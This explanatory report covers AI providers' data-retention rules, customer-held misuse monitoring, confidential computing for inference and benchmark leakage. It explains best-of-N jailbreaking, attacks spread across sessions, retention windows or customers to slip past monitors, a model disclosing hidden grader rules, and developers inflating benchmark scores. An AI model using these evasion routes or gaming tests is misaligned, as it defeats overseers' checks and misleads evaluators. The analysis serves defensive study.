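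The dispute over deleted logs continued in July 2026, when the news organizations asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of destroying millions of chat histories, as Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*. OpenAI called the allegations false. In August it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. As of 2 November, the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

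## Can a provider detect misuse without holding the data?

A host that discards each prompt after answering it has no stored text that a court could order it to preserve or an intruder could copy. But it also can't compare today's request with last week's, which is the only way to detect some attacks. To address this, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a system in 2026 in which customers keep control of the text and software searches it for signs of misuse.

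### Why a monitor needs memory

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a host can still run automatic checks on each request as it arrives. An attacker can defeat such checks by persistence. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

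1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately would block about 297 of them without linking them.

Other attacks consist of requests that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The use of a stolen API key is also hard to detect from any single request, because the only sign is a change from the owner's usual behaviour.

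The memory needn't contain the full text. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, a host could keep a fingerprint of each blocked prompt and count the near-duplicates. Houze's example is harder because, after the first conversation, the host would have to record that this customer had asked about a weakness in a particular company's software, and that note is itself sensitive. The host would also have to know in advance which details to record. A host that keeps the text can search it again when it learns of a new kind of attack. This is a good argument for storing text somewhere, but it doesn't establish who should store it or for how long.

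A monitor can see a whole attack only if all the steps fall within the storage period. Five steps taken a week apart span 28 days and fit inside a 30-day window. If the attacker waits ten days between steps, they span 40 days, and the record of the first step is deleted before the last step occurs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period but has not argued that detection requires 30 days specifically.

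### Why customers objected

Many corporate customers accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use models that required the provider to store their data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some companies must also follow strict rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the companies' own staff have.

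These customers objected to Anthropic holding their text and to its staff reading it, not to monitoring itself. They already monitored their employees for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. This account comes from Anthropic, which consulted more than 100 mostly large customers, so it may not represent smaller ones. An evaluator with a private test has a simpler objection, which is that a stored question can leak even if nobody at the host opens it.

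### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company finished an internal report in March on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, when it designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "covered models", it began requiring 30-day storage of their prompts and outputs on every platform. The rule mainly affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR), who had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. By default, no employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each access.

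Anthropic and AWS gave customers of Amazon's Bedrock service conflicting accounts of where their text went. Anthropic said that the text stayed in AWS. AWS's *Data retention* said that Bedrock shared it with Anthropic, and contrasted Fable 5 with an older model whose data didn't have to leave AWS. A cautious customer would have assumed that Anthropic received a copy. Bedrock blocked the two models until the customer explicitly allowed sharing, so nobody could agree to it by accident.

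In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company also planned to let customers hold the data, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and opened a public beta on 23 November.

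EFS changes where the text is stored, but someone must still store it, so the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is misleading. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* confirms that customers in the beta must keep prompts and responses for 30 days on their own cloud services.

In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had added the two 5.2 models on 9 November. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, under ZDR while they wait for EFS. They can use them only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

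### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank's AI agent asks Fable 5.2 to look for faults in the bank's payment software. The model reads the request in plaintext, and Anthropic's real-time checks apply as usual. The exchange then goes into the bank's own storage account at Amazon or Google. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* says Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, adds that the stored record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and response.

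Monitoring software then searches these records for patterns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that if the bank uses Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the software and the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told reporters that the software performs occasional 15-minute scans. This could mean that a scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. If it covers only 15 minutes of traffic, it would miss an attack spread over several days unless the software also stored earlier results.

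When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that lists the type of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The alert doesn't contain the prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. In its September announcement, Anthropic described alerts going to the customer. Turow has since said that Anthropic also gets an alert, though without access to the related text.

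It's unclear how the bank's team reads the flagged transcripts. According to Exame, the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Anthropic may provide a tool that opens the flagged ones. Otherwise the team would have to look up the numbers in the bank's own logs, so the bank would need to keep a second copy of its prompts.

The September design offers customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A customer that turned on only customer storage would control where its data was stored, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review it.

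### How Private Safety Processing works

For OpenAI's ZDR customers, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.

OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any risk found, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and investigates in its own systems. It can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material to appeal, explain legitimate work or support an investigation. An appeal can therefore give OpenAI's staff access to text that the design otherwise keeps from them.

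OpenAI promised to publish a technical paper in September, when it planned to start the rollout. The rollout began that month, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, but the paper doesn't appear to have come out by late November. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim without the paper. Outsiders still have no explanation of where the monitoring software runs, how it gets permission to decrypt the text and how it decides which exchanges are related.

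### Who can still read the text

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that EFS will give customers "complete privacy", the same as under ZDR. This is roughly true of Anthropic's storage, where an intruder shouldn't find the text of covered requests, but less true of the whole arrangement, because there is now a 30-day copy that ZDR would not have created.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company's software may still have access to data that its employees can't see. The software has to decrypt a record to search it, possibly on a machine that the customer doesn't control. Even if the customer holds the key, it has to let the software use it. The customer could withdraw permission, but that would stop the monitoring and probably end the customer's access to the model.

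The model's own server already handles every prompt in plaintext, so the main added risk is that an intruder who took over the monitor might also be able to read the previous 30 days of prompts.

Customers also have to trust that the monitor sends out only what the company has described. An update could make a program that reports a category report a whole paragraph instead. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of such systems. Attestation could let a customer check which version was running before releasing the key, but neither company is reported to offer this for its monitor. An independent audit would also help, though neither company had published one when DeepLearning.AI compared the designs in August.

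### Where the risk and the cost go

Customer storage splits one large collection of prompts into many smaller ones, so a thief who breaks into one bank's account gets only that bank's text. The total amount of stored text is about the same, though, and its safety now depends on each customer's security team. Large banks may protect it as well as Anthropic would, but smaller companies may not.

The thieves in Dragos's canary experiment listed an account's stored files soon after testing a stolen AWS key. An EFS customer whose cloud key leaked could have its record files stolen too. If the files are encrypted as Anthropic describes, the thief could read them only if the stolen key also allowed decryption. Customers should therefore keep the permission to read the storage separate from the permission to use the encryption key.

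Legal exposure also shifts to the customer when the customer holds the records. In the New York Times case, the preservation order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had none of their text. A court could order a customer that keeps 30 days of records to preserve them. DeepLearning.AI's article also raises the possibility that a party suing the AI company might try to obtain records held by its customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed this possibility.

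Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, reading and writing, use of keys and data transfers. Turow expects the cost to be "immaterial" compared with their other cloud fees. That is plausible for storage. If each exchange takes 20 kilobytes, a million exchanges a day add up to 600 gigabytes over 30 days, which is little for a company with that much traffic. Staff time will probably cost more, because customers now have to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security.

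### What a provider can't check

The narrow signal protects the customer's text but makes it harder for the provider to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Suppose a monitor examines one million sessions, of which ten are attacks. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It raises about 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1% of which are real. A reviewer who sees only "cyber, high severity" can't dismiss most of the false alarms quickly, as they could with the transcripts.

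Both companies leave this sorting to the customer. That should work well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the misuse. It should also work when an agent goes beyond its instructions. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert warns the attacker, who can report that nothing was wrong. Restricting the service to approved organizations makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an approved company can still have a dishonest security team.

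If the provider acted on the signal alone, it would cut off some legitimate customers. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given few details of how it will handle false alarms. The provider could instead let software investigate. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. Such a system might give the provider a better-supported verdict without sending it the text, but the provider would have to trust a verdict its staff couldn't check.

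Separate storage might also hide attacks spread across several customers. If someone steals keys from ten customers and uses each key for a small part of the attack, no single customer's records contain the whole pattern. The provider could compare alerts from all ten, but only if the monitor had found each part suspicious enough to report. Neither company has explained how it would handle this case.

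### What a private test would expose

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, soon declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions under the June rule, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The foundation's policy in *ARC Prize Verified* requires every model company it tests to agree to ZDR. The foundation still expects some leakage over time, so it calls these questions "semi-private" and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

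EFS would probably satisfy the wording of such a policy, because Anthropic promises to keep no copy of the covered text. The questions would instead be stored in the evaluator's own cloud account. This adds little risk for an evaluator who already stores them there, but an evaluator who keeps them on a machine with no internet connection would be creating an online copy for the first time. That copy may also be more valuable than the original file, because it can include a worked solution in the model's reasoning.

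The table shows what the provider's arrangements would leave behind after a test, assuming that everyone keeps their promises.

| Arrangement | Where the test is stored | What the provider's staff could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for covered models | With Anthropic or a cloud partner, for at least 30 days | The full text of flagged exchanges |
| Temporary ZDR on Fable models | Nowhere at the provider, apart from the usual ZDR exceptions | Results of the real-time checks |
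| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The evaluator's cloud account, for 30 days | An alert and metadata |
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Infrastructure the evaluator controls | Category and severity of a flagged risk |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the evaluator's key | Category and severity of a flagged risk |

EFS protects requests sent through Anthropic's Messages API, the ordinary way for a program to use Claude. Exame reports that this protection doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, so EFS leaves some of the same gaps as ZDR.

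Tests of dangerous abilities are the hardest case for either system. A set of questions about hacking or toxic chemicals is likely to look like misuse, and an evaluator who asks each question 100 times to get a reliable score may look like someone attempting a best-of-N jailbreak. An alert wouldn't reveal the questions, but if the provider suspended the account, the evaluator might have to show the questions to the provider's staff or abandon the test.

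The evaluator can reduce this risk by telling the provider about the test beforehand and agreeing on what would count as proof of legitimate work. Retired questions of the same kind might be enough. But the provider would then know which account was running the test, and could in principle treat its requests differently from ordinary traffic.

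## How is data protected while a model processes it?

Customer-managed keys and short retention periods protect only stored text. A host can run the model in an enclave to keep the machine's operator from reading a prompt during processing. The operator still starts the enclave, supplies its memory and carries its network traffic.

Hosts that use enclaves for language models usually protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares its hardware with others. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recent shift from smaller enclaves on PC hardware. The program that manages a server's virtual machines, called a hypervisor, can normally read and change all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this.

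### Memory encryption on the processor

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD protects data during processing. A small security processor on the main chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and sends it directly to the memory controller, the part of the chip that reads and writes main memory. The hypervisor never receives the key. The controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when it returns, so the data is in plaintext only inside the chip.

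Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from swapping encrypted blocks or restoring an old one. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks the table when a program uses a page. If the hypervisor has tampered with the page, the virtual machine receives an error. Intel's TDX differs mostly in naming and firmware details.

This protection ends at main memory. Software inside the enclave has to encrypt anything it writes to a disk or sends over the network.

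### The link to the GPU

Language models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA has published few details about how its H100 GPU protects data, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked it out partly by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

When the GPU starts, it establishes a shared secret with its driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine. They derive separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. To send a prompt, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, an area of memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the prompt and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU sends answers back the same way.

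A firewall on the GPU stops the operator from bypassing this route. With the protection on, 99.78% of the researchers' attempts to read the GPU's control registers returned zero. About a thousand of roughly four million registers still returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do.

| Place | State of the question | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores and caches | Plaintext | A flaw in the software inside the enclave |
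| Main memory | Encrypted | An attack on the memory hardware |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Timing and unencrypted metadata |
| GPU memory | Plaintext on the H100 | A break-in to the virtual machine, or probing inside the GPU's package |
| Disk and network | Whatever the enclave's software sends | Software that doesn't encrypt it |

Accounts differ on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted on the newer B200, while Gu and colleagues say that code and data must be in plaintext for the GPU to use them. The account by Gu and colleagues is better supported for the H100, because they examined its data paths, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security as given. To read this memory, an attacker would probably have to open the GPU's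 package, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

Large models also need several GPUs. The B200 encrypts traffic between them, but the H100 machine that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time.

Gu and colleagues found some gaps in the link's protection. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable, so the operator can follow when commands run and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Neither problem directly reveals the prompt's text. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They couldn't assess the route used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because CUDA's code is closed.

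### Attestation, step by step

A dishonest operator could run an ordinary server and claim that it was an enclave. Attestation lets the customer check before sending anything.

The process begins while the virtual machine is loading. On AMD's chips, the security processor hashes each page of the initial software together with the result so far:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(page i), address, type, permissions)

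The final value is the measurement. It changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order. It typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small set of initial files and the startup settings, but nothing loaded afterwards. The measured software has to check later files itself, for example by comparing each disk block with a known hash. A report therefore identifies the model's weights only if the measured software is built to check them.

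The customer then sends a nonce, a random number chosen for this one request. The enclave passes it to the security processor, which includes it in a signed report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form as:

report = Sign(H(code), nonce)

The key that signs the report comes from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer issues certificates that let anyone verify the signature. Without the nonce, an operator could replay a report made before it replaced the software. The enclave also adds a hash of the public key for its encrypted connection to the report. Without this hash, the operator could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and decrypt the customer's data on another.

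Next, the customer's program verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Asad and colleagues list several more checks, including that debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough and the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificate. The GPU produces its own report, and the program compares the measurements in it with a list from NVIDIA. The customer needs both reports because a correct processor report doesn't show that the GPU's protection is on.

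The program sends the question only if everything matches. The same check can also determine whether a key to encrypted model weights is released.

### Why the software has to be reproducible

A measurement on an AMD chip is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. It identifies the software but doesn't describe it, so the customer needs a way to match the string to code that someone has read.

If a host publishes its source code, an evaluator can compile it to find the expected measurement. If the result differs from the report, the host may be running altered software, but the compiler may also have written the current time into the program, or the build may have downloaded a newer version of a component. A reproducible build removes these variations, so the same source code always produces the same bytes.

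The evaluator doesn't have to rebuild the software personally. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person who rebuilds it and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. A host that won't publish its code could let an auditor rebuild it, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

Every software update changes the measurement, so somebody has to repeat this work. As a shortcut, AMD's system lets the virtual machine's owner sign the expected measurement, and the chip starts only a virtual machine that matches it. Customers can then accept any version signed with a key they trust, but the holder of that key could sign a bad version.

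Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers because the processor's internal code, the security processor's firmware and most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware are closed source. For these layers, a match shows only that the firmware is an approved version. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable for the processor because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't give one customer a special version. Sharing firmware reduces the risk of a targeted attack, but a flaw in it puts every customer at risk.

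### What a valid report doesn't prove

If a host's program copies every prompt to an outside server, the attestation report will correctly identify that program, but the customer will learn of the copying only if someone has read the code. Asad and colleagues also note that a report describes how the machine started. An intruder who later exploits a bug in the serving program can read prompts inside the enclave without changing the measurement.

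The software therefore has to keep out its own administrators as well as strangers. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the customer has checked the report. Their approach removes remote login and restricts what programs inside the enclave can send out.

The report also doesn't cover side channels. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can time its operations. Memory encryption doesn't change how quickly the server answers, so timing attacks on a shared KV cache may still work when the server runs inside an enclave.

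Duddu and He argue that running a model in an enclave isn't enough when several parties share the model, because its answer may contain one party's private input. An enclave also doesn't ensure that the answer is good. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, argues that attestation can show that the declared model processed an unaltered document, but not that the model made a good decision.

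### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a device called an interposer to intercept the traffic between a processor and its memory. All three require someone to open the server and install the device. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, so physical access is probably the main obstacle for an attacker.

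*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. As long as the key stays the same, the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so patterns in the encrypted data can reveal something about the contents. A software update can't fully fix this because the encryption hardware inside the processor would have to change.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affected an older generation of its server processors, which use DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 servers, including those running Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

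The attacks can expose secrets held in the enclave's memory and can also break attestation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker can use TEE.fail to extract attestation keys. An operator with such a key could sign a convincing report for a machine that has no protection, and a customer who followed every step above would still send it the question. The attacks would also weaken NVIDIA's protection, because the processor's virtual machine holds the keys for communicating with the GPU.

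Both processor companies replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Asad and colleagues add that AMD has since begun to narrow this exclusion. Its current firmware checks for one kind of memory manipulation at startup and records the result in the attestation report.

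The companies' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it leaves a gap for customers because the same cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. According to Asad and colleagues, the design assumes that this company might attack through the software it operates but won't attack its own hardware. *TEE Anchor* is right that guarded data centres offer more resistance, since an intruder would have to get inside. But guards don't help if the company itself is dishonest, and they may not stop an insider with the right pass.

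A customer should therefore find out who has physical control of the machine, which the measurement doesn't show. AMD's reports normally include an identifier for the chip, so a cloud company could publish a list of the chips in its guarded buildings, and customers could reject any chip not on it. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related idea, in which an organization endorses its enclaves.

A more recent attack needs no physical access. Asad and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shen and Qin, who used software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys on Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. An attacker with that secret can forge reports claiming any firmware version, so a rule that accepts only recent firmware wouldn't block them. AMD patched the flaw that made the attack possible, but a key stolen before the patch might still work. A cautious customer could refuse Milan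 chips.

### Services that use enclaves

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta run services of this kind. It warns that they don't give the same assurance as end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that look for abuse.

Apple uses this approach for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud. When it introduced the service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, Apple said it would publish the server software for researchers to inspect. It also said its devices would check each server's attested software against a public log and send data only if the software appeared there. Users and researchers still have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple designs both the servers' chips and the devices that check them.

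Microsoft's design is closer to what a company testing a model would need. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel TDX virtual machine and publishes an attestation policy. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, the program that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). Outsiders can check whether an attestation report matches these versions. This helps an evaluator, who also needs to know that the host hasn't swapped in a different model. A match doesn't show that the approved code is safe, though.

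Anthropic has published a technical approach that aims to keep both prompts and answers private. Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind it, but a customer could check a running service only if Anthropic also supplied attestation reports and the measurements to expect in them.

OpenAI's Private Inference is the newest of these services and the hardest to assess. Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers was testing it. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* describes it as an enclave-based service and the second part of a business package that began with Private Safety Processing. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the service works, who is testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost. Outsiders therefore can't check it yet. The project's leader said that OpenAI was acquiring more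 capacity for this kind of computing to expand the service.

Tetali argues that enclaves and attestation can support strong safety checks as well as privacy. A customer who combined Private Inference with Private Safety Processing would need attestation for both the model and the monitor.

### The cost in speed

Wang, Waqas and Smith sent requests at a fixed rate to two models, with and without protection (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid made similar paired comparisons on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, also using Intel TDX.

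| Hardware | Model and workload | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% fewer tokens a second; first token took 22% longer |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% fewer tokens a second; first token took 28% longer |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 35–39% penalty |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched and tuned software | Under 1% penalty |
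| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating answers | About 1.5% penalty |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating answers | About 3% penalty |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and about 43 billion weights | 10–13% penalty |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100 because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed. The table shows 15% and 17% because it divides by the normal speed. At the Mistral rate, a test that normally keeps the GPU busy for ten hours would take just under 12 hours.

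Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the encrypted commands between processor and GPU. Giving the GPU a piece of work took the processor about 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. A model may need many such commands to produce one token. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as one command, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Protection hardly affected the GPU's own calculations.

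This explains how one type of GPU can show penalties of both 35% and 1%. It may also explain some of the H100 result, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went. Traffic between GPUs adds a separate penalty, which tuning can reduce but not remove. Training has a larger penalty because its GPUs constantly exchange results.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software and benefits if enclaves appear to add little overhead. Their comparisons changed only the protection settings, and they say that NVIDIA independently reports similar overheads, though NVIDIA has an interest too. A host that installs standard software and turns protection on should expect overheads closer to the higher figures. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100 before testing with real traffic. With protection on, the larger model's throughput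 on the H100 stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 normally.

### Computing on encrypted data

Some cryptographic methods don't require trusting a chip. With homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts the question and the provider runs the model on it without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the customer can read it. An interposer would reveal nothing useful, because the question is never in plaintext on the provider's machine. With secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together by exchanging messages, without seeing each other's inputs.

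Both methods are still far too slow for large language models. Duddu and He cite reports of cryptographic methods taking hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take almost 17 hours. In the H100 tests, Mistral-7B ran fast enough to write an answer of that length in about 12 seconds with protection and 10.5 without.

The comparison is rough, because the figure of hundreds of seconds comes from several studies of different models, and Duddu and He are themselves proposing a system based on enclaves. But the gap is so large that a more careful comparison would probably not change the choice. Bicakci also calls homomorphic encryption impractical for models of this type by several orders of magnitude. Multi-party computation has comparable overheads, and the communication it needs grows quickly with model size.

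These methods also don't automatically show which model produced the answer. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular computation without revealing the model or the input. For a model with tens of billions of weights, producing such a proof currently takes too much computation for routine use.

Cryptography may be practical sooner for small parts of the work. Bicakci suggests running the language model in an enclave and using homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation for simple steps such as combining scores. Several evaluators could then publish a joint average without revealing their separate results, but they would still rely on the enclave to protect the questions.

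## How do private test questions leak?

Without an enclave, an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the model's host in plaintext. If the host also developed the model, the developer then has a copy of the test. Trask and colleagues warn that this copy could accidentally end up in a later model's training data, even with a contract and a no-logging policy.

### Losing value without training

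A developer can raise its score on a test without training on any of the questions. Suppose it has 27 versions of a model, each able to answer half of all such questions, and runs them all on the same 100-question test. Chance typically moves a score by about five points, so the best of the 27 will score around 60% if their errors are independent. If the developer publishes only that version, the published score will be about ten points too high. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading laboratory tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer.

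The developer can also use the test to guide its work. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testing many small models and unfinished versions helps a developer far more than a single score for the finished model. Staff who have read the questions can write similar ones for training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of optimization "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions themselves enter the training data.

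A careful developer may do none of this, but outsiders can't tell, so the test becomes weaker evidence as soon as the developer can read it.

### The routes out

Test questions leak most directly through the developer's own service. A program that picks difficult prompts from the logs for training could pick a test question without anyone noticing. In the LessWrong discussion, a mathematician who wrote questions for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, says that people often don't realize they are training on such data. Another participant thought a company was unlikely to search its logs for test questions on purpose, and put the chance at one in three or less.

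A model with web access can leak a question by searching for it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps web search off during its tests for this reason.

Once someone publishes a dataset, copies spread to other sites, and developers collect them along with the rest of the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a model that solved one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, and then wrote out the next four in their original order. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example". This suggests that its developer trained it on a copy of the file, not on scattered quotations.

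Contractors handle test questions before any model receives them. Epoch AI, the research organization that created FrontierMath, had its question writers sign confidentiality agreements. It also told them not to email the questions or use the online tools Overleaf or Colab, which would have put copies on other companies' servers.

Answers can leak too, especially if evaluators store them beside the questions. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, checks their work against rules they aren't supposed to see. One task asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden checks use. During normal work, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a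 model could guess some rules from convention, so the difference between the two models is better evidence of a leak than either count alone. Break-ins can also expose stored answers, as in the July 2026 theft of test solutions.

### How much a leak raises scores

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models on test data. The models had 34 to 344 million weights, and their training data mixed web text with copies of the 5,000 test problems and solutions in MATH, a public set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162 and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

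With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorized the text without learning the mathematics. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

A hundred copies made up a large share, 2%, of the largest model's training text, since one copy contains about 1.4 million tokens and the model trained on roughly 6.9 billion. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, a single copy would be about one part in seven million. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect. One logged test run therefore probably adds little to a score if it ends up in a huge web dataset. It could matter more in fine-tuning, where there is much less data.

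A single copy still left a trace. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text of the solutions better, and fitted this formula:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

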